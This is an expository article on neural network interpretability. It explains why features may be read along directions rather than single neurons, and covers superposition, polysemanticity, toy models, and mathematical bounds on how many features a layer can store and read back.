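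In the exclusive-or code, a feature is present when exactly one of two neurons, A and B, is on. Suppose A is on when a statement pairs a city with the right country, and B is on when the statement contains the word "not". Then the feature is present when the statement is true.

| Statement | A | B | True? | Projection onto (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in Australia | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
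| Paris is in France | 1 | 0 | yes | 0.71 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 0 | 1 | yes | 0.71 |
| Paris is not in France | 1 | 1 | no | 1.41 |

When A is on, the statement is true in one case and false in the other, and the same holds for B. No direction solves the problem either. Suppose that some weights *a* and *b* put the true statements at or above a threshold *t* and the false ones below it. The four rows then require

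0 < *t*, *a* ≥ *t*, *b* ≥ *t*, and *a* + *b* < *t*.

The two middle conditions make *a* + *b* at least 2*t*, which is more than *t* because *t* is positive, so the last condition cannot hold. Khapra derives the same contradiction in *Linearly Separable Boolean Functions*, a deep learning course lecture. The projection in the table distinguishes the true statements by their middling value, but reading a direction normally means that a higher value indicates more of the feature.

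| Code | On-off patterns | Best single neuron | Best single direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned (friendly or hostile) | 4 | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Rotated (friendly or hostile) | 4 | 75% correct | 100% correct |
| Exclusive-or (true or false) | 4 | 50% correct | 75% correct |

Adding a neuron can make the exclusive-or code readable along a single direction. If neuron C is on exactly when A and B are both on, then A + B − 2C is 1 for the true statements and 0 for the false ones. An MLP block can compute C by applying ReLU to A + B − 1. So a feature that can't be read along any direction in one layer may be readable along one in a later layer.

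Like the exclusive-or, most possible features of four on-off neurons can't be read with a threshold along a single direction. Four neurons have 16 patterns, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 ways to decide which patterns count as having a feature. Only eight of these can be read by checking whether one particular neuron is on or off. A threshold along some direction can read 1,882, or about 3 percent, and the share shrinks rapidly as neurons are added. Directions can therefore read far more features than single neurons can, but they would still almost always fail if features were chosen at random from all the possibilities, so their success depends on which features training produces.

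### How long would an explanation have to be?

Any rule that assigns a number to each on-off pattern is a sum of a constant, a term for each neuron, a term for each pair that counts only when both neurons are on, and similar terms for larger sets. For the statements about Paris, the rule is A + B − 2AB, which includes a term for the pair. With n neurons there are 2^n possible terms, as many as there are patterns. Whether a researcher can read the neurons one at a time depends on how many of these terms can be left out without losing much.

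This table gives the number of entries of each kind for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and how long a person would take to read them at one per minute without a break.

| Entries for | Number for n = 14,336 | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 14,336 | 10 days |
| Pairs | 102,753,280 | 195 years |
| Triples | about 4.9 × 10^11 | 934,000 years |
| Whole patterns | about 10^4315 | about 10^4310 years |

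Software that handled a million entries a minute would get through the pairs in under two hours and the triples in about eleven months, but no conceivable speed would be enough for the activation patterns of the whole layer. A neuron-by-neuron explanation can therefore work even if the neurons aren't perfectly independent. Researchers could add many exceptions involving two or three neurons, as long as larger groups rarely matter.

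Olsen, Whitlock and Roudi (2024) tested a similar shortcut on neurons in the cortex of rats in *The quality and complexity of pairwise maximum entropy models for large cortical populations*. They modelled how often each on-off pattern occurs, using only how active each neuron is and how strongly each pair is correlated. For 20 neurons, that takes 210 numbers instead of about a million. The model worked very well for groups of fewer than 20 neurons but generally worse for larger ones, though it could still predict some things well, such as how many neurons would be active at once.

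Olsen and colleagues studied how often patterns occur, not what they mean, so their result does not directly apply to language models. But it illustrates the danger of looking at only a few neurons at a time, because an explanation that ignores larger groups can do well on 20 neurons and get worse as the number grows.

### Directions have combinations too

Describing a layer with directions instead of neurons still leaves a huge number of combinations. If each of m directions can be active or inactive, there are 2^m combinations, which is the same number as before if there are as many directions as neurons. With 100,000 directions, there are about 10^30,103 combinations, or about 3 × 10^185 if exactly 50 directions are active at a time. If the number of combinations made neurons unreadable, it would make directions unreadable too.

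Directions help only if each one keeps its meaning regardless of what else is active. In the rotated code, the friendliness indicated by a given activation of neuron B depends on how formal the text is, but the projection onto (0.71, 0.71) gives the friendliness score at any level of formality. Someone who knows the two directions can interpret a combination they have never seen, just as someone with the 64 labels can interpret a new state of the alarm word.

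Neuroscientists test for this property directly with cross-generalized decoding, in which they fit a direction using examples from one condition and then try it in another. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues used this test in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026), a study of two macaques that learned an exclusive-or rule. The monkeys saw a colour and then a shape. Blue followed by a square and green followed by a diamond brought a reward, but the other two combinations did not.

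Wójcik and colleagues simulated neurons that responded to random mixtures of colour, shape and the exclusive-or of the two. They could read each of the three variables along a direction in the neurons' activity. But a direction fitted under one condition, such as blue, did no better than chance under another, such as green. So a direction can be accurate in the condition where it was fitted and still fail in others. In a second simulation, where the neurons responded mainly to the exclusive-or, the direction for it worked in both conditions.

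At first, the recordings from 376 neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex resembled the random mixture. As the monkeys learned, colour and shape became harder to read, while the exclusive-or remained readable. When the monkeys later applied the rule to new stimuli, the old and new conditions lined up along a shared direction. Learning changed how well directions generalized, which no one could have predicted from the number of possible patterns.

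Language models can fail the same test. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted linear probes (directions found with labelled examples) to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on similar statements. On statements with "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored false statements higher than true ones. One would expect this if those layers represented whether the city and country match but had not yet combined this with the negation.

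The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues compared a direction that reverses for negated statements with one that does not. In layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, and the stable one for about 10 percent. In layer 12, each accounted for about 33 percent, and by the middle layers the stable direction dominated. An earlier study had looked only at layer 12 and concluded that reading truth requires two dimensions. Poulis and colleagues think the model was only halfway through the computation at that layer.

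A direction's meaning can also change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B that separated correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions about basic facts. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a couple of reversed answers, the wrong answers scored higher along the direction than the right ones.

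The direction may have represented which answer the model was supposed to give rather than factuality, so Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new one that also worked on opposite day. When they replayed a conversation about whether the model is conscious, the new direction remained roughly accurate for general questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's own topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. Some other direction might have stayed accurate throughout, but testing this one only on general questions would not have revealed the reversal.

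### The argument with its missing premises

A valid argument from the number of patterns to directions needs several further steps. One version is:

1. A layer with thousands of neurons has far too many possible patterns for anyone to explain them one by one.
2. A complete explanation must therefore consist of a manageable number of parts, and each part's meaning must hold, with few exceptions, whatever the other parts are doing.
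3. For many of the features that the network uses, no single neuron is such a part.
4. For these features, some direction is such a part.
5. There are few enough of these directions to list, and researchers can find them.
6. So researchers should read the layer through directions instead of through single neurons.

Premise 1 is mathematical, and it still holds after correcting for sparse activity and the limited number of inputs. Premise 2 follows from it if a complete explanation has to cover patterns that nobody has seen yet. A researcher who only wants to explain one behaviour, or the model's answer to one prompt, does not need a complete explanation.

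Premises 3, 4 and 5 are empirical. The aligned code satisfies premises 1 and 2, but premise 3 is false for it. In the exclusive-or code, premise 3 is true and premise 4 is false. Counting can support premise 3 only when a layer represents more features than it has neurons, because some features then can't have a neuron of their own. This requires counting features rather than activation patterns, and only experiments can show how many features a trained layer represents.

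The field's case against reading networks neuron by neuron is also mostly empirical. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with authors from many of the main research groups, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) call dividing a network into neurons, attention heads or layers the "naive approach". Their main evidence is that researchers have found polysemantic neurons in both artificial networks and brains, which supports premise 3, the one that Arora and colleagues dispute. They do not appeal to the number of patterns. The review gives less support to premises 4 and 5, since it counts the weak theoretical foundations of current decomposition methods among the open problems.

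Premise 3 can also be true of some features and false of others. If most features had their own neuron, or a group of three or four, reading neurons would still be practical for most purposes. The evidence therefore has to be quantitative. For example, researchers could measure the share of neurons whose activity can be predicted from a short label, or compare the number of neurons needed to account for a behaviour with the number of directions needed.

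## Why does one neuron respond to several unrelated things?

In ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, neuron 1929 in the second-to-last layer responds strongly to lipstick and to wild boars. Neuron 1506 responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites these two neurons as typical of what researchers find when they try to interpret individual neurons.

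Polysemantic neurons like these are the main evidence that many features have no neuron of their own. They can arise in at least four ways. A layer may represent more features than it has neurons, so some features share neurons. It may have enough neurons but store its features along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Two features may come to be represented by the same neuron by chance at the start of training. Or a neuron may respond to a combination of properties because later layers can use the combination. How much it helps to read directions instead of neurons depends on the cause.

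### Superposition in a toy model

Elhage and colleagues studied the shortage of neurons with networks so small that they knew every feature in advance. The input is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a higher S means sparser features. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

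h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W contains m weights for each feature, which form the feature's direction in the hidden layer. The network multiplies each feature's direction by its value and adds up the results to get h. To read a feature, it projects h onto the same direction, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. Training minimizes the average of

I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x′₂)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ)²,

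where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Storing an extra feature reduces this loss, but once the directions overlap, interference increases it.

The smallest case has two features and a single hidden number, h. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, analyzes this case for features that are independently on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise. If the network stores one feature and always outputs 0 for the other, its expected error is p. It could instead give the features the weights 1 and −1, so that h is 1 when only the first is on and −1 when only the second is. ReLU(h) then reads the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second. This fails only when both are on, because they cancel out and the network misses both, so the expected error is 2p².

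| Chance that a feature is on | Error if the network drops one feature | Error if the two features share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

Sharing is better whenever p is below one half. If the network outputs the dropped feature's average instead of 0, the error from dropping it is p(1 − p), and sharing is better only when p is below one third. Sharing's advantage depends on the ReLU, because without it the best readout would explain only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

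Training produces such solutions without anyone designing them. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and five hidden dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were always active, the network gave each of the five most important ones its own dimension and dropped the other 15. As the features became sparser, the network stored more of them by letting their directions overlap, at first in opposite pairs. The less important features overlapped first, and the most important ones did so at higher sparsity. A network without the ReLU kept only the top five at every level of sparsity.

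With two features and one dimension, a small change in sparsity or importance could abruptly switch the best solution from dropping a feature to having it share the dimension, or from sharing to giving it a dedicated dimension.

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature had:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / [(Ŵᵢ · W₁)² + (Ŵᵢ · W₂)² + … + (Ŵᵢ · Wₙ)²]

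Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. The denominator measures how many features share that direction. For three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, the projection of each feature onto another is −1/2, so D is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In the trained networks, the fractions clustered at a few values.

| Fraction of a dimension | Arrangement | Features and dimensions |
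|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | Tetrahedron | 4 in 3 |
| 2/3 | Triangle | 3 in 2 |
| 1/2 | Opposite pair | 2 in 1 |
| 2/5 | Pentagon | 5 in 2 |
| 3/8 | Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 in 3 |
| 0 | Feature not learned | – |

Elhage and colleagues suspect that these tidy shapes are partly peculiar to the toy model.

The triangle also shows that sharing fails when more than one feature is active. If one feature has the value 1 and the others are 0, the three projections are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and ReLU removes the two errors. If two features have the value 1, each reads as 1/2. If all three do, their directions cancel, and the hidden layer is the same as when no feature is active.

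### From shared directions to shared neurons

The hidden layer in these experiments has no nonlinearity, so one could rotate it freely, and its numbers aren't neurons in the sense used here. When Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to the hidden layer too, the features lined up with individual neurons. In networks with ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature when the features were often active. With sparser features, neurons began to represent several. At some levels of sparsity, the same network had some neurons that represented one feature and others that represented several.

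Another experiment tested whether features can share neurons for computation as well as for storage. The network had to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), computing each absolute value separately takes two neurons, so 40 neurons would be enough for only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the trained network handled more than 40 features by sharing neurons among them.

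The neurons for the most important features tended to remain dedicated to them. Many others had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few more, so their strongest activations came from a single feature, while weaker ones could come from any of several. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers have seen the same pattern in real language models. Someone who labels such a neuron from its strongest activations will therefore tend to overlook its other features.

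### Which features share?

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats sharing as a problem of dividing a limited number of dimensions among features. Features share dimensions only if giving any one of them slightly more of a dimension would reduce the loss by the same amount. A feature that is much more important than the rest gets a full dimension, and one that matters too little gets none.

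Shi and colleagues explain that, in that paper's model, whether any features share depends on the average fourth power of a feature's value divided by the square of its average second power. Sharing can be worthwhile only if this ratio is above 3, its value for a bell curve. For a feature that is usually 0 but is 1 or −1 with a total probability of p, the ratio is 1/p, so p must be below one third. Rare features easily meet this condition, but the threshold applies to one particular loss function.

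The width of the layer also matters. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy model on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow layers represented more features than they had dimensions but dropped the rest, even though all the features were statistically identical. Wider layers represented a larger share, until at a critical width all of them were represented.

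With E active features out of n, the critical width grows roughly as E × log(n/E). For 50 active features out of 10,000, this is about 265 times a constant that depends on how much the features' values vary. In layers much narrower than the critical width, most of the loss comes from features the layer doesn't represent. In much wider layers, the loss comes from interference between features and is inversely proportional to the width. When some features are active more often than others, the network represents the common ones first and needs a wider layer to represent them all.

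These experiments assume that features occur independently, but words such as "December" and "Christmas" often appear together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network on Wikipedia passages. The input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, and the network had to reconstruct this list from a much smaller hidden layer.

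Interference between related words was useful. An active "December" adds to the reading for "Christmas", which is usually right. The directions for the 12 months formed a circle, and words on similar topics formed clusters. The clusters were clear with 200 hidden dimensions and weaker with 800, but they reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.

The penalty favours this arrangement because it needs smaller weights. If the network exploits the correlations by projecting everything onto 200 dimensions, the squared weights add up to about 200. If it instead gives all 10,000 words directions of length 1 and filters out the interference with ReLU, they add up to about 10,000.

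Correlations between features therefore affect which ones a polysemantic neuron is likely to respond to. Elhage and colleagues found that networks tend to let features interfere when they are never active together, usually by giving them opposing directions. Lipstick and wild boars rarely appear in the same photograph, so combining them would do little harm. Under tight compression, features that often occur together may also share a neuron, and one that responds to both December and Christmas would look less strange than one that responds to lipstick and wild boars.

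### Features that do not line up with neurons

A layer can have polysemantic neurons even if none of its features overlap. In the rotated code for friendliness and formality, for example, the two features were at right angles in a layer of two neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* attributes polysemanticity to the freedom to change axes, which nonlinearities only partly counteract.

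To see how a nonlinearity rewards alignment, suppose that two features, x and y, have values between 0 and 1. Aligned neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(y), which preserves both values. Rotated neurons compute

A = ReLU(0.71 × (x − y))

B = ReLU(0.71 × (x + y)).

If x is 0 and y is 1, A is 0 and B is 0.71. If x and y are both 0.5, A and B have the same values, so no later layer can distinguish the two inputs. If the difference matters for the output, training would favour the aligned neurons.

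This pressure can be weak. If x and y are never active together, the rotated neurons lose nothing, since A/0.71 gives x and (B − A)/0.71 gives y. So the less often two features occur together, the less the network gains from aligning them with neurons. The network can also avoid the nonlinearity by adding 1 to A's weighted sum, which keeps the sum positive for every x and y, so ReLU has no effect. Elhage and colleagues saw their networks do this when the hidden layer had adjustable constants and the task did not require a nonlinearity.

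Sometimes mixed neurons are simply the natural way to do a calculation. For example, a network can multiply two numbers by using

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4,

with some neurons responding to x + y and others to x − y. A researcher who varies x and y separately would find that the neurons respond to both. One could equally say that x + y is the real feature and that the researcher was looking for the wrong ones.

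### Collisions at the start of training

Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte et al. call this incidental polysemanticity and show that it can occur even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

One version of the toy model adds a penalty on the total size of the weights. While the network learns a feature, training increases each of the feature's weights in proportion to its current size, but the penalty reduces them all by the same fixed amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink until the feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one that happened to start with the largest weight. If the same neuron starts with the largest weight for both dogs and aeroplanes, it may end up representing both.

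With m neurons, the chance that two features collide in this way is 1/m. In about half of these cases, the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and only one remains on the neuron. In the other half, the signs are opposite and the neuron represents both features, one with positive activation and the other with negative. The n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so about n²/(4m) neurons should become polysemantic. For 256 features, that is 64 neurons in a layer of 256, or 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments across this range of widths agreed with the formula.

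Preventing polysemanticity by adding neurons therefore takes far more neurons than features. To bring the expected number of polysemantic neurons down to one, a layer would need about 16,000 neurons for 256 features and about 25 million for 10,000 features. However, these networks received only one feature at a time, so collisions didn't hurt their performance. If dogs and aeroplanes sometimes appeared together, training would favour separating them. Lecomte et al. also found that noise in the neurons' activations can cause incidental polysemanticity, so the penalty isn't the only possible cause.

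Directions do little to separate the features in these collisions, because both lie along the same neuron's axis, with opposite signs. To tell them apart, one must check whether the neuron's activation is positive or negative.

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that the starting point of training also mattered. On a task with 512 features, networks whose neurons started with negative constants ended up with more single-feature neurons than networks whose constants started at zero. The networks with more single-feature neurons also performed better when there were more than 512 neurons, while the more polysemantic networks performed better when there were fewer. So when there were more neurons than features, polysemantic neurons were partly a result of a poor starting point.

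### Neurons that respond to combinations

Neuroscientists use the term "mixed selectivity" for brain cells that respond to several aspects of a task at once. In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings of 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects in sequence and had to remember the objects and their order. In one task they then had to recognize the sequence, and in the other they had to recall it by looking at the objects in the right order. Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two tasks gave 24 conditions.

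Many neurons responded to a combination differently from the sum of their responses to its parts. For example, one neuron responded to a particular first object, but more strongly in the recognition task.

Such neurons let a linear readout (a weighted sum of activations compared with a threshold) make more distinctions. Suppose every neuron's response is the sum of one part that depends on the object and another that depends on the task. No linear readout can then separate object 1 in task R and object 2 in task S from object 1 in task S and object 2 in task R, for the same reason that no direction could read the exclusive-or code. Adding a neuron that responds only to object 1 in task R can make this separation possible.

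There are 2^24, or about 17 million, ways to divide 24 conditions into two groups. Rigotti and colleagues estimated that a linear readout could make all of these divisions from neurons like those recorded. To reach this number, they had to enlarge the population by reusing recorded neurons with the objects' identities swapped. With simulated neurons that each responded to only one aspect of the task, the readout could make fewer than 256 divisions.

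The mixing also appeared to matter for behaviour. When the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, a readout could still identify both objects, but it could make far fewer divisions than on correct trials. Rigotti and colleagues traced the difference to the nonlinear part of the neurons' responses.

They also altered the data so that each neuron's average activity was the same in both tasks. A readout of the whole population could still identify which task the monkey was doing. A researcher who checked neurons one at a time, averaging over the objects, would have concluded that the neurons contained no information about the task.

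It is less clear how common this kind of mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited amounts in two cortical areas, with more in the prefrontal area. Mixing can also make individual stimuli harder to recover from noisy neurons, as it did in a 2015 analysis by Orhan and Ma that Shi and colleagues describe.

### Telling the causes apart

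A polysemantic neuron is therefore not proof of superposition. Under Prieto and colleagues' definition, which doesn't mention neurons, features are in superposition if their directions overlap and some decoder can still recover each feature accurately. Features at right angles don't meet this definition, even if single neurons respond to several of them. The two features in an accidental collision meet it because their directions are exact opposites, but the layer may still have no more features than neurons. To show that a layer has more features than neurons, researchers have to count the features they can recover.

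| Cause | How to check for it | Do directions help? |
|---|---|---|
| More features than neurons | Count the recoverable features and compare with the number of neurons | Yes, apart from interference |
| Features at right angles but not aligned | Look for a rotation that gives each feature its own axis | Yes, they can recover the features exactly |
| Accidental collision | Retrain from other random starting weights or with more neurons | Not if both features lie on one neuron's axis |
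| Useful mixing | Test the properties separately and together | Yes, if the readout combines many neurons |

These checks are hard to carry out because most of them require knowing the features, which researchers do in toy models but usually not in trained language models. Retraining can also give an ambiguous answer. Correlations in the data influence which features share a neuron, so superposition may produce similar groupings in different networks. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

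A method that removes one cause can also make another worse. Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy networks by penalizing the total size of the hidden activations, though the networks then performed worse. A similar penalty produced accidental collisions in the networks of Lecomte et al.

Mixture-of-experts models may reduce superposition with less computation, because they have many more neurons but compute only a few of them for each token. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would have less superposition. As of September 2026, Shi and colleagues had found no direct test of this prediction.

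## How many features can be stored as directions in one layer?

In a space with d dimensions, at most d directions can all be at right angles to one another. The directions of a layer's neurons form one such set, and rotating them gives others. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer with 14,336 neurons could store at most 14,336 features, the same limit as if each feature had its own neuron.

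A layer can store more features if their directions only have to be almost at right angles. The overlap between two directions is the projection of one onto the other, or the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 at 90 degrees, 0.1 at about 84 degrees and 0.2 at about 78 degrees. Allowing overlaps of this size enormously increases the number of directions, but a later layer must still be able to read the features back.

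### Directions that are almost at right angles

The standard proof picks directions at random. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) set each of a direction's d entries to 1/√d or −1/√d by coin toss. The squares of the entries add up to 1, so every direction has length 1. The overlap between two such directions is a sum of d terms, each equal to 1/d or −1/d, which mostly cancel. The typical size of the overlap is 1/√d, or about 0.016 for d = 4,096, the width of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B.

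Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent random terms strays from its average, shows how rare large overlaps are. The chance that two random directions overlap by e or more is at most

2 exp(−d e²/2).

With m directions there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap by e or more is below m² exp(−d e²/2). If m is no larger than exp(d e²/4), this number is below 1, which means that some choices of directions have no such pair at all. So there is always a set of about

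exp(d e²/4)

directions in which every pair overlaps by less than e.

| Every overlap below | d = 4,096 | d = 14,336 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 | about 7,800 |
| 0.1 | about 28,000 | about 4 × 10^15 |
| 0.2 | about 6 × 10^17 | about 2 × 10^62 |

These guaranteed minimums are useless for very small overlaps. A guarantee of 13 directions adds nothing, because the space already has 4,096 axes that don't overlap at all. At this width, the estimate exceeds 4,096 only if overlaps of about 0.09 or more are acceptable. For a fixed overlap above that, the estimate grows very fast with width, because doubling the width squares the number of directions.

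The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 is a more general result of the same kind. Take any N points, in a space with any number of dimensions, and any e between 0 and 1. There is then a linear map f into a space with only about (log N)/e² dimensions, up to a constant factor, such that every pair of points x and y satisfies

(1 − e) |x − y|² ≤ |f(x) − f(y)|² ≤ (1 + e) |x − y|².

The map nearly preserves all the distances. To get feature directions from the lemma, we take a space with one axis per feature and use the origin and the tips of the unit vectors along the axes as the points. After the map, these vectors have lengths close to 1 and their tips are about √2 apart, so the vectors are almost at right angles.

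There are also limits in the other direction. The Welch bound gives the smallest overlap that is possible when m directions share d dimensions. However one arranges them, at least one pair has an overlap, ignoring its sign, of at least

√((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

The proof uses an m-by-m table of the overlaps between every pair of directions, including each direction with itself. Because the directions lie in d dimensions, the table has at most d nonzero eigenvalues (numbers that describe how it stretches space), and these add up to m. The sum of their squares equals the sum of all the squared overlaps, and it is smallest when d eigenvalues each equal m/d, so the squared overlaps add up to at least m²/d. Each direction's overlap with itself is 1, so subtracting m from m²/d and dividing by the number of other entries, m(m − 1), gives the square of the bound.

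With 4,097 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is 0.00024. With twice as many directions as dimensions it is 0.011, and it stays below about 0.016 for any number of directions. For very large sets, a 2003 theorem by Noga Alon gives a stronger bound: d must be at least of order (log m)/(e² log(1/e)), so the number of directions can grow at most exponentially in d.

### Why fitting directions in is not enough

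The toy model that stored two on-off features in a single number h, with weights of 1 and −1, failed when both features were on. With weights of 1 and 2, each of the four combinations gives a different h: 0, 1, 2 or 3. But the feature with weight 1 is on when h is 1 or 3 and off when h is 0 or 2. No single threshold on h can separate these cases, so reading that feature takes a nonlinear calculation.

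With further weights of 4, 8, 16 and so on, one number with unlimited precision could store arbitrarily many on-off features. Shi and colleagues point out that the number of dimensions therefore limits how many messages a layer can store only if precision is also limited.

Even at a realistic precision of 16 bits per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers has 65,536 bits, far more than the about 2,133 needed to record which 100 out of 100 million features are on. But each neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of these numbers, so the information has to be in a form that weighted sums can extract.

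Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the problem with colours. They store the amounts of red, green and blue in two dimensions, along three directions that are 120 degrees apart:

red (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87), blue (−0.5, −0.87).

(The factor 0.87 is √3/2, rounded.) Every pair has an overlap of −0.5, and 0.5 is the Welch bound for three directions in a plane, so no other arrangement spreads them out better. But the three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount of red, green and blue to a colour leaves its position unchanged. A dark red with the amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with (1, 2/3, 2/3) both end up at (1/3, 0). White and black also share a position, like the fully active and the empty input in the toy model's triangle, and no method of reading the position could tell them apart.

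If at most two of the three features can be on, every colour has its own position again. Yellow, which is full red and full green, is at (0.5, 0.87). Projecting this onto the three directions gives 0.5 for red, 0.5 for green and −1 for blue. Multiplying these readings by 2/3 and then adding whatever constant makes the smallest of them zero recovers the exact values, 1, 1 and 0. The constant differs from colour to colour, so no fixed weighted sum of the readings can recover the values. The correction also depends on knowing that at least one feature is off.

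Interference adds up similarly in larger layers. If k features are on, each with a value of at most 1, and every overlap is below e, then the error in reading any one feature is below k × e. With overlaps of up to 0.1, ten active features could produce an error of nearly 1, which is nearly as large as the signal from a fully active feature. So the 28,000 directions that fit into 4,096 dimensions at this overlap may not all be readable features.

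### Reading any combination of k features

Garg and colleagues worked out how wide a layer must be for linear readout. They distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, which people often conflate. Linear representation means that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. Linear accessibility means that, for each feature, a fixed weighted sum of the activations recovers the feature's value with an error below some tolerance t.

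The direction used to read a feature can differ from the direction used to store it. Suppose a layer stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6. Reading "cat" with the weights (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and reading "happy" with (0, 1.25) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". Neither reading has any interference from the other feature, even though the stored directions are far from perpendicular. Garg and colleagues showed that features can still be readable when all the stored directions are nearly parallel to one another.

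Separate reading directions cannot remove all the interference when there are more features than dimensions. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves a lower bound for m features in d dimensions. If each linear readout gives 1 when only its own feature is on, the average squared interference is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), the square of the Welch bound.

The theorems of Garg and colleagues concern m features, of which any k can be on at once, with values between −1 and 1. For linear readout to work on every such combination, a width of order

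k² log m

is enough, and a width of order

(k²/log k) × log(m/k)

is necessary. (The necessary width assumes that m is much larger than k.) Both grow roughly with the square of k but only with the logarithm of m. A layer can therefore store exponentially many features that are linearly readable, but only if few of them are on at once.

To show that the larger width is enough, one can use the same direction to store and read each feature, and choose random directions whose pairwise overlaps are all below t/k. The total interference from k active features is then below t. Setting the estimate exp(d e²/4) equal to m, with e = t/k, gives d = 4k² ln m / t².

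The proof that a width of this order is necessary takes more steps, because it has to cover every possible choice of storing and reading directions:

1. Make a table in which row i and column j contain the reading for feature i when only feature j is on. The entries on the diagonal must be close to 1. The table has rank at most d, since everything passes through d numbers.
2. By Alon's theorem, a table of low rank with ones on its diagonal must have some large entries elsewhere. Garg and colleagues apply this to every group of m/(4k + 1) features. If d is too small, each group contains a pair whose interference is more than t/k.
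3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then implies that there are very many such pairs. There are so many that at least one feature's reading suffers interference of more than t/k from at least 2k others.
4. At least k of these push the reading in the same direction. When exactly those k features are on, the error exceeds t.

Adding a constant and a nonlinearity such as ReLU to each readout does not change the growth with k. Garg and colleagues proved nearly the same lower bound for on-off features whose readouts only have to fall on the right side of a threshold. ReLU never reverses the order of two values, so it cannot separate cases that a threshold could not already separate.

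Nonlinear recovery needs far less width. This result comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing signals from few measurements when most of their components are zero. A width of order k log(m/k) is enough to store m features so that any combination of k active ones can be recovered exactly. The decoder finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activation vector. The rule for recovering yellow was a case of this, with the extra condition that amounts of colour can't be negative.

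### Ten active features and a hundred

The theorems cover every possible combination of active features, including those with the most interference. For a typical combination, some of the interference is positive and some negative, so most of it cancels. With random directions, the error from k active features is usually about √(k/d) rather than proportional to k.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turned this into an explicit guarantee. For a fixed set of k active features and random directions, with no noise, the chance that any of the m readings is off by t or more is at most δ if

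d ≥ (2k/t²) × ln(2m/δ).

This grows in proportion to k instead of k². The table below compares the requirements for 100 million features, with an allowed error of 0.5 in the linear cases and a failure probability of 1 percent for typical combinations.

| What has to work | Width | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear recovery of every combination | k ln(m/k), times an unspecified constant | 161 | 1,382 |
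| Linear readout of every combination, necessary | (k²/ln k) × ln(m/k), times an unspecified constant | 700 | 30,000 |
| Linear readout of every combination, sufficient | 16k² ln m | 29,473 | 2.9 million |
| Linear readout of a typical combination, sufficient | 8k ln(200m) | 1,898 | 18,975 |

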